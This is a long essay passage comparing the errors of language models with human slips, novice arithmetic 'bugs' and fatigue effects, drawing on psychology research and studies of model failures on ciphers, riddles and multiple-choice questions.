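# Do the errors of language models resemble those of human novices or tired people?

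## Slips, novice mistakes and fatigue in people

Most people who check the output of language models learned to check by checking other people's work. An engineering manager expects a new recruit to fail on the hard parts of a job and reads those parts twice. An editor reads copy more carefully if a reporter filed it at two in the morning. These habits work for checking language models only if the models' errors resemble those of beginners or tired people. Psychologists know a good deal about human errors. Collections of slips of the tongue go back to the 1890s, laboratory work on failing attention to the 1940s, and computer-aided catalogues of schoolchildren's arithmetic errors to the 1970s.

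Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that the patterns of human error do not carry over to AI. They first describe four of these patterns. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, as most of us would with calculus. Their mistakes cluster, so one calculus error makes another likely. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance, so someone who cannot do calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". Many safeguards rely on such patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation.

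Language models, in their view, differ from this pattern in each of these respects. Their errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly over subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It sounds as confident when it is absurdly wrong as when it is right. Because a model does not tire, they recommend asking it the same question many times in slightly different words, which no human expert would tolerate. They acknowledge some similarities: small changes of wording sway models, as they sway people answering opinion polls, and some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than its middle.

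The essay gives no error rates for people or models, and models have changed a great deal since January 2025. Its claims can still be tested. Each claim is partly about people, and that part is less secure than it sounds. Skilled people slip while doing what they do best, schoolchildren apply wrong procedures without hesitation, and a night without sleep has little measurable effect on the accuracy of reasoning.

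### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the context. The process repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.04. About four in a hundred attempts will name Sydney, although the model does not change between attempts. Operators can reduce this variation by having the software always take the most probable token.

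The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that developers set during training. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, so each request, or call, is a separate computation. A model can use earlier work only if it appears as text in the context, such as previous turns of a conversation, a file, a page of notes, or the model's own earlier output. That text can grow very long when the model runs as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop and lets it use tools.

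Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens go into the context like any others, and the final answer depends on them. A wrong step can make the answer wrong, but a later step can also correct the error.

### Slips and lapses

People often fail at things they know how to do. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, and built a theory of action to explain them. In this theory, skilled action depends on schemas, which are organised units of memory that can each guide a piece of behaviour. The intention activates a parent schema, which activates child schemas for the component steps, and each child schema takes effect when its triggering conditions are met. The person needs to think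 about the steps only at a few critical points.

In a capture error, a frequent or well-learned sequence of actions takes over from a similar one that the person meant to carry out. Norman gives the example of driving home from the university with a plan to stop at the fish shop. The route to the shop is almost the same as the route home, so the plan adds only one schema, which has to trigger at a particular corner. If its activation has faded by then, the driver follows the usual route and arrives home without fish. One of Norman's informants, who had been playing cards, counted photocopies as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King".

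In a description error, the intention is right but too vague to pick out one object. For example, someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening, or throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. In a mode error, the person misreads the situation and does something suited to a different one. Norman took the name from text editors in which the same keystrokes enter text in one mode and give commands in another. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in the wrong mode deleted the whole manuscript and made the deletion impossible to undo.

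Other errors, called lapses, are failures of memory. A person may walk to the kitchen and open the refrigerator, but forget on the way what they wanted. Skipping a step, such as forgetting to put water in the coffee maker, is also a lapse.

Norman acknowledged that slips are hard to classify from behavior alone, because most have several causes and many fit more than one category. For example, a man whose office telephone rang picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in", which could be a mode error, a description error or a capture error. Classifying a slip requires knowing the intention as well as the act, so Norman recorded what the person had been thinking where he could. He also declined to give percentages, since observers don't notice every slip and choose which ones to write down.

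The British psychologist James Reason (2008) also classifies errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. If the person acted without any prior intention, Reason does not count the event as an error. If there was an intention but the action did not go as planned, it was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was at fault, and the error is a mistake. In his hospital examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease makes a mistake, and so does a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he or she does not know that the disease calls for one. A pharmacist who reads "5 milligrams" cannot tell from the figure alone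 whether the physician made a slip or had a false belief about the dose.

Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that intrude on the intended action. Given Norman's warning about counting slips, this figure should be treated as rough. The conditions that produce these intrusions are better established. Habits intrude during well-practised tasks in familiar surroundings, when the person's attention is elsewhere and something in the plan or the setting has changed. In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a country route that he normally drove with a single-decker. The bus struck a low railway bridge and six people died. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty of skill, because only a skilled person can carry out a routine without paying attention to it.

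His scheme rests on an older one. As the software blog Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts, Reason built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had designed a control room for a nuclear reactor and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. In 1983 Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels of performance:

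- At the skill level, behaviour runs as a smooth automatic pattern once the person has formed an intention. The person usually cannot describe how it is done.
- At the rule level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure that has worked before, and can generally report the rule.
- At the knowledge level, no stored rule fits. The person has to form an explicit goal, reason from some mental model of how the thing works, and test plans in thought or by trial and error.

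Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and mistakes at the other two. Rasmussen took an example from operators' testimony to the US Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator had read a high gauge level as a sign of too much water, as he had learned from the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents that the designers had foreseen. A colleague described the crew trying to work out which procedure to follow when nobody had written one for what was happening. Both men were competent, but they were looking for a rule in a situation that had none.

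Reason argues that all these errors occur when something needed for correct performance is missing, whether attention, a memory, a piece of knowledge or a clear signal, and the mind fills the gap with a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In a children's game that exploits this tendency, one child asks another a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, then asks what to call the white of an egg. Nearly everyone wrongly says "yolk". As a general law, Reason's account is too flexible, because after almost any error one can find something that was missing. Its more specific prediction is that people's errors should tend towards the common answer and seldom towards the rare one. Schneier and Sanders suspect something similar in language models, which may offer a familiar place name such as "America" even when the question concerns somewhere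 more exotic.

Their picture of human error at the edge of knowledge leaves out a large class of human errors. The driver who comes home without fish knows the way to the shop. The picture also omits that people often have a good chance of noticing such errors. Norman found that people caught many of their slips, some in the act, as when one person was about to pour tea into an opened can of tomatoes that stood beside the cup. To catch a slip, a person must compare what happened with what was intended, at the right level of detail. One driver meant to ask a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and then repeated the request while both grew more frustrated. Norman suggests that the driver's speech was being checked for whether the word "window" came out properly, and it did, so the driver missed the error. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing happens that could draw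 attention to them. Abigail Sellen, whose *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, also found that people realise their own errors in many different ways, and remarked that psychologists had largely ignored the subject.

### The mistakes of novices

Beginners have few automatic routines, so their errors come more often from a faulty procedure than from habit. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic, where a researcher can write down every step of the correct method and look for the altered step that reproduces a pupil's answers.

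A pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 42 − 18, the pupil takes 2 from 8 to get 6 and 1 from 4 to get 3, and writes 36 instead of 24. For 503 − 257, the same rule gives 4, 5 and 3 from right to left, so the pupil writes 354 instead of 246. For 58 − 23, the rule gives the correct answer, 35, because no column needs borrowing. The pupil has followed the same procedure perfectly all three times, but a teacher who marks only right and wrong would think the pupil is sometimes careless. Education researchers call a wrong procedure of this kind a mal-rule.

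In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) called such faults bugs, a word borrowed from programming. One of their examples is a student who adds correctly but never resets the carry to zero. In 328 + 917, the student adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, and correctly gets 4 in the middle column. On the left, 3 + 9 makes 12, but the student adds the old carry again and gets 1345 instead of 1245. In 989 + 52, the right column makes 11 and the middle one 14, so the carry has grown to 2 by the left column, and the student gets 1141 instead of 1041. The student gets 216 + 13 right because it has no carry. Brown and colleagues point out that the fault is natural in a child who counts carries on the fingers and forgets to fold them down again.

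In another of their cases, a teacher had believed for much of a school year that one boy's arithmetic was random, and at first Brown and colleagues thought so too. Then they noticed that many of his answers consisted largely of ones. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. In one word problem, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2975 and 1828. He wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17 and 3 for 2 + 1, which gave 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where for 8 × 6 he wrote the 4 of 48 and ignored the 8.

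The errors did cluster, as Schneier and Sanders say human errors do, but around a single step that came up in several of the topics a teacher would have sorted them into. An observer who has not found the rule behind such errors will think they are random, and this applies to the "seemingly random" errors of a language model as much as to a schoolboy's.

Brown and colleagues concluded that, in their experience, students were generally very good at following procedures, but the procedures were often the wrong ones. This contradicts a common belief among teachers that pupils fail because they follow procedures badly. Larger samples followed, and by 1980 *Repair Theory*, by Brown and VanLehn, reported that two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY, had analysed thousands of students' work and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined subtraction errors. The number of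 different bugs was surprising. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn describes them as small, local misconceptions with systematic effects, in which one piece of a mostly sound method is wrong.

Mal-rules are less permanent than the catalogue might suggest. In repair theory, a pupil reaches an impasse when the procedure they learned gives no next step, for example when borrowing from a zero. The pupil then improvises a repair, such as skipping the zero and borrowing from the column beyond it, or writing down something easy and moving on. Each repair produces its own pattern of wrong answers, or bug. A pupil who meets the same impasse again may choose a different repair, so one bug can replace another within a single test. VanLehn called this bug migration, and when he retested pupils after a short interval, many no longer showed their earlier bug. They still had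 the same gap in their knowledge but got round it differently. Someone comparing two test papers from the same week could easily mistake the change in errors for carelessness.

In a study published in 1981, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues asked advanced physics students and undergraduates who had recently taken mechanics to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped the problems by what appeared in the text or diagram, such as springs or inclined planes. The advanced students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could both go under conservation of energy. If beginners sort problems by appearance, some of their errors should come from treating problems that look alike the same way when they need different solutions.

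Rasmussen links his three levels to an earlier account of learning by the psychologist Paul Fitts, in which a learner passes through cognitive, associative and autonomous phases. With training, the learner moves from the knowledge level to rules and then to automatic skill. The typical errors should change along the way from mistakes to slips, so beginners and distracted experts need different remedies. The expert needs a reminder at the right moment, but a reminder to be careful would not have helped the boy who wrote down his carries, because he was already being careful.

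This literature offers little evidence that people notice their own ignorance. They may notice it when they lack a whole subject, and people who never studied calculus generally know that they didn't. A pupil with a mal-rule has no such signal, because the procedure runs to the end and produces a number. Even at an impasse, where the pupil might well sense that something is missing, the usual response in repair theory is to patch the procedure and hand in an answer.

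### Fatigue

Tiredness covers at least two things, time spent on a task and time spent awake, and they respond to different cures.

The study of time on task began when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why the quality of watch-keeping fell during a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the work, in which participants watched a pointer move round a clock face in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. His results, published in 1948, showed that detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals during a monotonous task is called the vigilance decrement. Later laboratories found the same pattern of decline at different levels of accuracy. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, reproduces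 three early curves. In one, detection falls from about 85 to 75 per cent of signals, and in the other two it falls from around 70 to a little over 50 per cent.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds shorter working periods and amphetamines, which helped for a time. In a 1958 experiment that the Dalhousie review describes, even 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

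Signal detection theory, which psychologists studying vigilance adopted in the early 1960s, offers two explanations for a drop in detections. The watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell signals from non-signals, or may be as sensitive as before but demand more evidence before reporting anything. False alarms help to distinguish the two, since a more cautious watcher makes fewer of them. In experiments in 1963, one pair of researchers found greater caution and another found a loss of sensitivity. Others proposed that the watcher stops looking for stretches at a time, which would lower both detections and false alarms and could be mistaken for a mixture of the other two causes. *The vigilance decrement* leaves the question open but reports recent challenges to the claim that sensitivity declines.

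Researchers also dispute why the decline happens. Some think continuous watching uses up a mental resource, while others think monotony makes the mind disengage. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested these explanations by varying what people did during an interruption. In the larger of their two experiments, 521 students watched a screen for small ovals that appeared slightly farther from the centre than the rest. The students did two blocks of this task and then had a 1.76-minute interruption. Some rested while a message counted down the time, some carried on with the same task, and the others did a different task involving letters, verbal memory or spatial memory. The experiment measured sensitivity with A′, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

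After the rest, A′ rose from 0.860 to 0.913, a gain of about half the pre-break standard deviation. Among those who continued without a pause, it fell from 0.874 to 0.831, a loss of about a third of a standard deviation, and their responses slowed by 41 milliseconds. Participants who switched to other tasks scored in between. Those given the verbal memory task, which had the least in common with watching for ovals, came closest to the group that rested. If monotony were the only cause of the decline, a new task should have helped at least as much as watching a countdown, but it helped less. Helton and Russell concede that resting students may have daydreamed, which would also relieve monotony. The watches lasted only minutes and the participants were mostly young students, so the results should not be extended to a night shift. Still, two minutes of rest restored performance, so the decline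 was not due to a lack of knowledge.

Lack of sleep is another matter. In 2010 Lim and Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, pooled 70 articles with 1,533 participants, all of them healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. They expressed each effect as a standardised difference (Hedges's g), in which −0.2 is conventionally small, −0.5 moderate and −0.8 large. Their results fall along a slope:

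| Kind of test | Effect on accuracy | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (press when a signal appears) | −0.762 (lapses) | −0.732 |
| Working memory | −0.555 | −0.515 |
| Complex attention | −0.479 | −0.312 |
| Short-term memory, recall | −0.383 | no estimate |
| Processing speed | −0.245 (not significant) | −0.302 |
| Reasoning | −0.125 (not significant) | no estimate |

Sleep loss most impairs the simplest task, pressing a button when a light comes on. This requires almost nothing except continuous attention, which a sleepless person cannot sustain. Scores on reasoning tests, which most people would call harder, barely change. Lim and Dinges suggest that performance on complex tasks may decline less because an engaging task helps to hold attention, or because the brain recruits additional mental operations to deal with it. But the reasoning result rests on only twelve comparisons,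 and they warn that they could have missed a real effect. They also left out studies of decision-making because the measures differed too much to combine. A sleepless night may well impair judgement in ways that a logic test does not measure.

*Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, a more recent study, uses very short smartphone tests to compare performance at 22:30 with performance at three times the next day, after a night without sleep. Simple attention again showed the largest effect, and lapses became more frequent.

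The most distinctive feature of sleep loss is uneven performance, which averages hide. In 2001 Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges reported on people who took a reaction-time test repeatedly over several days without sleep. Their responses were still often quick, but very late responses and complete misses were scattered among them, and the swings grew wider the longer people stayed awake. The researchers called this state instability. Someone in this condition can look capable for a minute and then miss a signal entirely. In the meta-analysis, hours awake predicted how much accuracy suffered, and Lim and Dinges add that sleep loss makes performance decline more steeply with time on task. A break can help with the effects of time on task, but people need sleep to recover from the hours awake.

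Fatigue makes a person's existing weaknesses more likely to show, but it does not turn them into a novice. A bookkeeper at the end of a double shift may skip a line or copy a figure twice, but will not start making the novice's mistake of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. Reason lists fatigue, along with fear, heat and noise, among the stressors that make errors more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that human error rises and falls with fatigue, provided the errors are mainly missed signals, late responses and dropped steps.

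Slips, novice mistakes and errors from fatigue therefore follow different patterns, but an observer can rarely tell from a single wrong answer which kind it is. To tell them apart, an observer has to watch the same person repeatedly, on tasks that vary in familiarity, difficulty and length.

| | Slips and lapses | Novice mistakes | Errors of fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they fall | In familiar, well-practised tasks, often where the plan departs from routine | At the step where the learner's procedure is wrong or missing, in whatever topic uses that step | In monotonous watching and simple responses; accuracy of reasoning changes little |
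| Whether they repeat | Occasionally; the person usually gets the same action right, though the same situation may trap many people | Yes, whenever the step comes up, until the learner switches to another mal-rule | At irregular moments, and more often as time passes |
| What makes them worse | Distraction, preoccupation, a change of plan or surroundings, fatigue | Unfamiliar problems, and problems that look alike but need different methods | Time on task without a break, and hours awake |
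| What removes them | Attention or a reminder at the critical point, and surroundings that invite fewer confusions | Finding the faulty step and teaching it | Rest, interruption or feedback for time on task; sleep for sleep loss |
| Whether the person notices | Often, during the act or soon after; less often when a step is left out | Rarely, because the procedure runs to the end and gives an answer | Rarely for a missed signal, unless someone gives feedback |

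## What would count as resemblance, and what model design predicts

A language model's error may look like a beginner's or a tired person's without being much like it. Two errors can be alike at four levels:

- They fit the same label, such as "copying error".
- They fall on the same items, or consist of the same wrong answers to those items.
- They become more or less frequent under the same manipulation, such as a rest, a distraction or practice.
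- They have the same cause.

Suppose a bookkeeper working late copies the invoice number 48179 as 48719, and a language model makes the same swap on the same invoice. A supervisor would call both copying errors. After a night's rest, the bookkeeper copies numbers accurately again. A night's pause doesn't change the model's chance of making the swap, because its parameters are fixed. Putting spaces between the digits changes the tokens the model receives and could well change its error rate, but the bookkeeper would hardly notice the spaces.

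Giving a model's error the same label as a human error is weak evidence of resemblance, because an observer can nearly always find some human error that looks similar. It is more useful to a reviewer if models and people get the same items wrong, since this shows where to look for errors. If rest or practice changes their errors in the same way, this shows which remedies will carry over from people to models. Researchers can't observe a shared cause directly, so they have to infer it from the other three kinds of resemblance.

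In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models made decisions by learning from the outcomes of earlier choices. Their overall choice rates were similar to people's, but recent outcomes had a much stronger influence on each choice than they did in people.

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports another pattern that looks human. Seven models judged which of two letters occurred more often in a sequence. When they answered directly, they gave far too much weight to the last letters and slightly too much to the first few, much as people best remember the beginning and end of a list. When they reasoned before answering, they weighted every position almost equally. A person with a pencil could also keep a tally, so the resemblance might hold in both conditions. Testing this would require giving people the same sequences with and without a pencil.

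### Measuring error agreement

Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most items even if they work in completely different ways, so raw agreement says little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. They marked each answer only as right or wrong. If two solvers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which they should agree by chance is

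c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 1 when the solvers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If two solvers each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are expected to both be right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. They must then both be right on 72 questions and both be wrong on 12, which is three times as many shared failures as chance would produce.

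Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition program, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network that its designers modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks tended to fail on the same pictures, and these were mostly not the ones that people found hard. These programs are much simpler than language models and work on images, so only the study's method applies to language models.

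This method records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if one solver calls a dog a cat and another calls it a bicycle, they count as agreeing just as much as if both had called it a cat. Studies of language models therefore often count identical wrong answers as well. Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a person is right 60 per cent of the time, they can agree on at most 65 per cent of items, which happens when the person fails every item the model fails. They would agree on 59 per cent by chance, so their kappa cannot exceed about 0.15. As models improve, a low kappa may only mean that they make fewer errors.

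A high kappa does not prove a shared method either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same list by different steps. They also recommend showing the items to each participant in a different order. People lapse more towards the end of a session, so if everyone saw the same items last, fatigue alone would make their errors agree.

### Why models might make human errors

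Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text includes human errors, so if many writers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their writing well has to give Sydney some probability. It could learn a common mal-rule, an incorrect procedure that students apply consistently, from online homework in the same way.

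This first stage produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reach correct solutions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average standardised difference was small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, however, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

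The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Their measure covers all responses, right or wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about errors. Still, the argument from training data seems to apply best to base models, which few people use for work. A model trained further on human experimental data predicted people's responses better in new experiments too, so the loss is not inevitable.

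A second reason to expect a likeness is that a system that predicts text should favour frequent answers, as people do in Reason's account of slips. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

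GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, GPT-4 decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also did well at applying the formula 9/5 x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did worse with 7/5 x + 31, which takes the same steps and has no everyday use.

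Some of these errors look very much like slips. When the correct answer ended in the odd phrase "a bridge of their owl", the models tended to write "own". McCoy and colleagues expect that people would do the same, because earlier experiments found that readers often mentally repair an implausible sentence such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". They doubt that people would be as sensitive to probability on ciphers, where a person can follow the rule letter by letter. But they tested no people, and say a firm conclusion would require giving people the same items.

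Those numbers are now out of date. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking for a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". The model also used more reasoning tokens on improbable answers. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but used far more tokens for the second-letter version, which is rarer.

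The later reasoning model o3-mini made few errors on the basic cipher. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested it on all 25 possible shifts with a plain step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy was between 93.6 and 98.4 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, while GPT-4o reached 79.5 per cent. The study used only highly probable seven-letter strings, so it did not test whether improbable answers remained harder. Current models are far stronger than any of these.

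Removing all evidence from a task exposes a model's preferences. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model strongly preferred certain shifts, and these preferences differed between models. As in Reason's account, a default takes the place of missing evidence. But if models trained on broadly similar text have different defaults, there is little reason to assume that those defaults match people's.

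Reasoning models can also solve a familiar problem instead of the different one they were given. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and competition problems. One puzzle specified that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits could not grow. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the Fibonacci sequence for multiplying rabbits. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, but a model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

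The outcome looks like one of Norman's capture errors, but it arises differently. Norman's driver forgot the plan to stop for fish, whereas the model's reasoning includes the unusual condition and then explains it away. That is closer to a mistake than to a slip. A reminder would probably help the driver, but the Tower of Hanoi problem already contained one.

### Why their errors might differ

Many human slips depend on having a body, which a language model lacks. A typist, for example, hits the wrong key because it is next to the right one. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard, which a person can do by looking down. It got no sentence entirely right. Even when the prompt included the keyboard layout as rows of letters, it typically made eight errors per sentence, and a prompt that listed every replacement reduced this to four.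 The model had learned something about keyboards from text, but too little to do the task.

A model also does not build up a sleep debt. Each call is a separate computation that starts from the same state, so accuracy on the same request with the same context should not depend on how many requests came before it or how long ago the last one was. Accuracy could still decline during one long task, because the context grows and may fill with the model's own errors. A break would not reverse this decline, although a fresh context might.

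The order of learning differs too. A pupil learns to subtract single digits before learning to borrow, so a teacher can usually assume that a pupil who borrows correctly knows the earlier step. A model's training text mixes primary-school arithmetic with research papers, so the model won't necessarily be more reliable at the simpler skill. Its performance depends partly on how often something appears in that text. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested were better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but less common numbers, such as 59, whereas children learn to count to the smaller numbers first.

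Models also receive their input in a different form. A person reading a word can see its letters, while a model receives only tokens, so a change that barely affects a human reader can give the model a very different input. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 per cent of the time when the prompt gave them in digits and 39 per cent when it spelled them out in lower case. When the words alternated between small and capital letters, accuracy fell to 17 per cent. Tokenisation probably contributed to the drop, but the rarity of such text may have too, and the experiment did not separate the two. In the example of the miscopied invoice number, the model may therefore have swapped the digits because of how they were grouped into tokens, a cause that has no counterpart in the bookkeeper.

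### Fair comparison

Whether people and models make similar errors also depends on the conditions each works under. The psychologist Chaz Firestone and others, whose argument McCoy and colleagues take up, warn against penalising one system for limits unrelated to the ability being tested. If a person has to add twenty numbers mentally while a model can write out every step, their errors may differ only because the person has no paper. A model that must answer immediately is at a similar disadvantage against a person who has time to think.

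Examiners design tests for people around the errors people make, so these tests may never trigger errors peculiar to models. Most questions also have one right answer, so a highly accurate model will look human just by answering correctly. McCoy and colleagues add that most model behaviour is human-like in some ways and not in others, which lets experimenters find whatever they expected. They propose predicting from a model's training where it should fail, testing those predictions, and only then asking how closely the pattern of failures resembles a person's.

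*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult matching is. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 people on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models solved 84.9 per cent of the original riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. Inventing a trick accounted for 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

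The models had evidently memorised many of the riddles. Given the first 40 per cent of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word, and they could do this for a large share of the riddles. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its altered version, as one would expect if they were giving the original answer out of habit.

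Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people and models fail in opposite directions. But they excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the people had no memorised answer that could intrude. The people also had no time limit, while the models answered without extended reasoning. A fairer test of whether the models' errors resemble human slips would use people who know the riddles by heart and are answering quickly. The result does show that a reviewer who has never heard a riddle will be surprised by where these models fail, but not whether a person with the same habits would fail there too.

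Recent writers still disagree about whether language models err as people do. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that models fail in "unhumanlike" ways. People who have one skill often have similar ones, while a model that solves advanced mathematics may fail a primary-school problem. One of her examples is a problem about how many kiwis someone picked over three days, which includes the detail that five were smaller than average. Such irrelevant details made several models do much worse. But Mitchell gives no figures for schoolchildren on the same problems, and some children might well subtract the five small kiwis too.

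Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, take the opposite view in a review of 363 articles. They argue that sceptics compare models with an idealised human who reasons logically, when real people also rely on statistical patterns and approximation and are prone to biases and distorted memories. This is a fair correction, and the evidence on bus drivers and schoolchildren in the previous section supports it. But they set out to argue that models and people are very much alike, and "bias" and "memory distortion" are broad enough to cover very different errors.

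Both sides accept that models lack a human body. Neither the essay nor the review tested whether people and models choose the same wrong answers when given the same questions.

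## Whether models give the same wrong answers as people

A model and a class of students may miss the same question for unrelated reasons. If they also give the same wrong answer, coincidence becomes less likely. How much less likely depends on how many wrong answers were available and how popular each one was.

### Multiple-choice questions

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called distractors, and good ones attract students who have a particular misunderstanding. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in mathematics, science, reading and other subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5 per cent of the students were right. The researchers gave the questions to models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

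They scored the models in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. In the second, they gave it only the question and measured the probability it assigned to the full text of each option, averaging over tokens so that long options would not score lower because of their length.

When the models chose between answer letters, 49 to 59 per cent of their errors matched the wrong answer that students chose most often. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the probability a model gave to a wrong answer and the share of students who chose it was 0.28 to 0.37. When the models chose between the full texts of the answers, 39 to 44 per cent of their errors matched the students' most common wrong answer, and the correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18.

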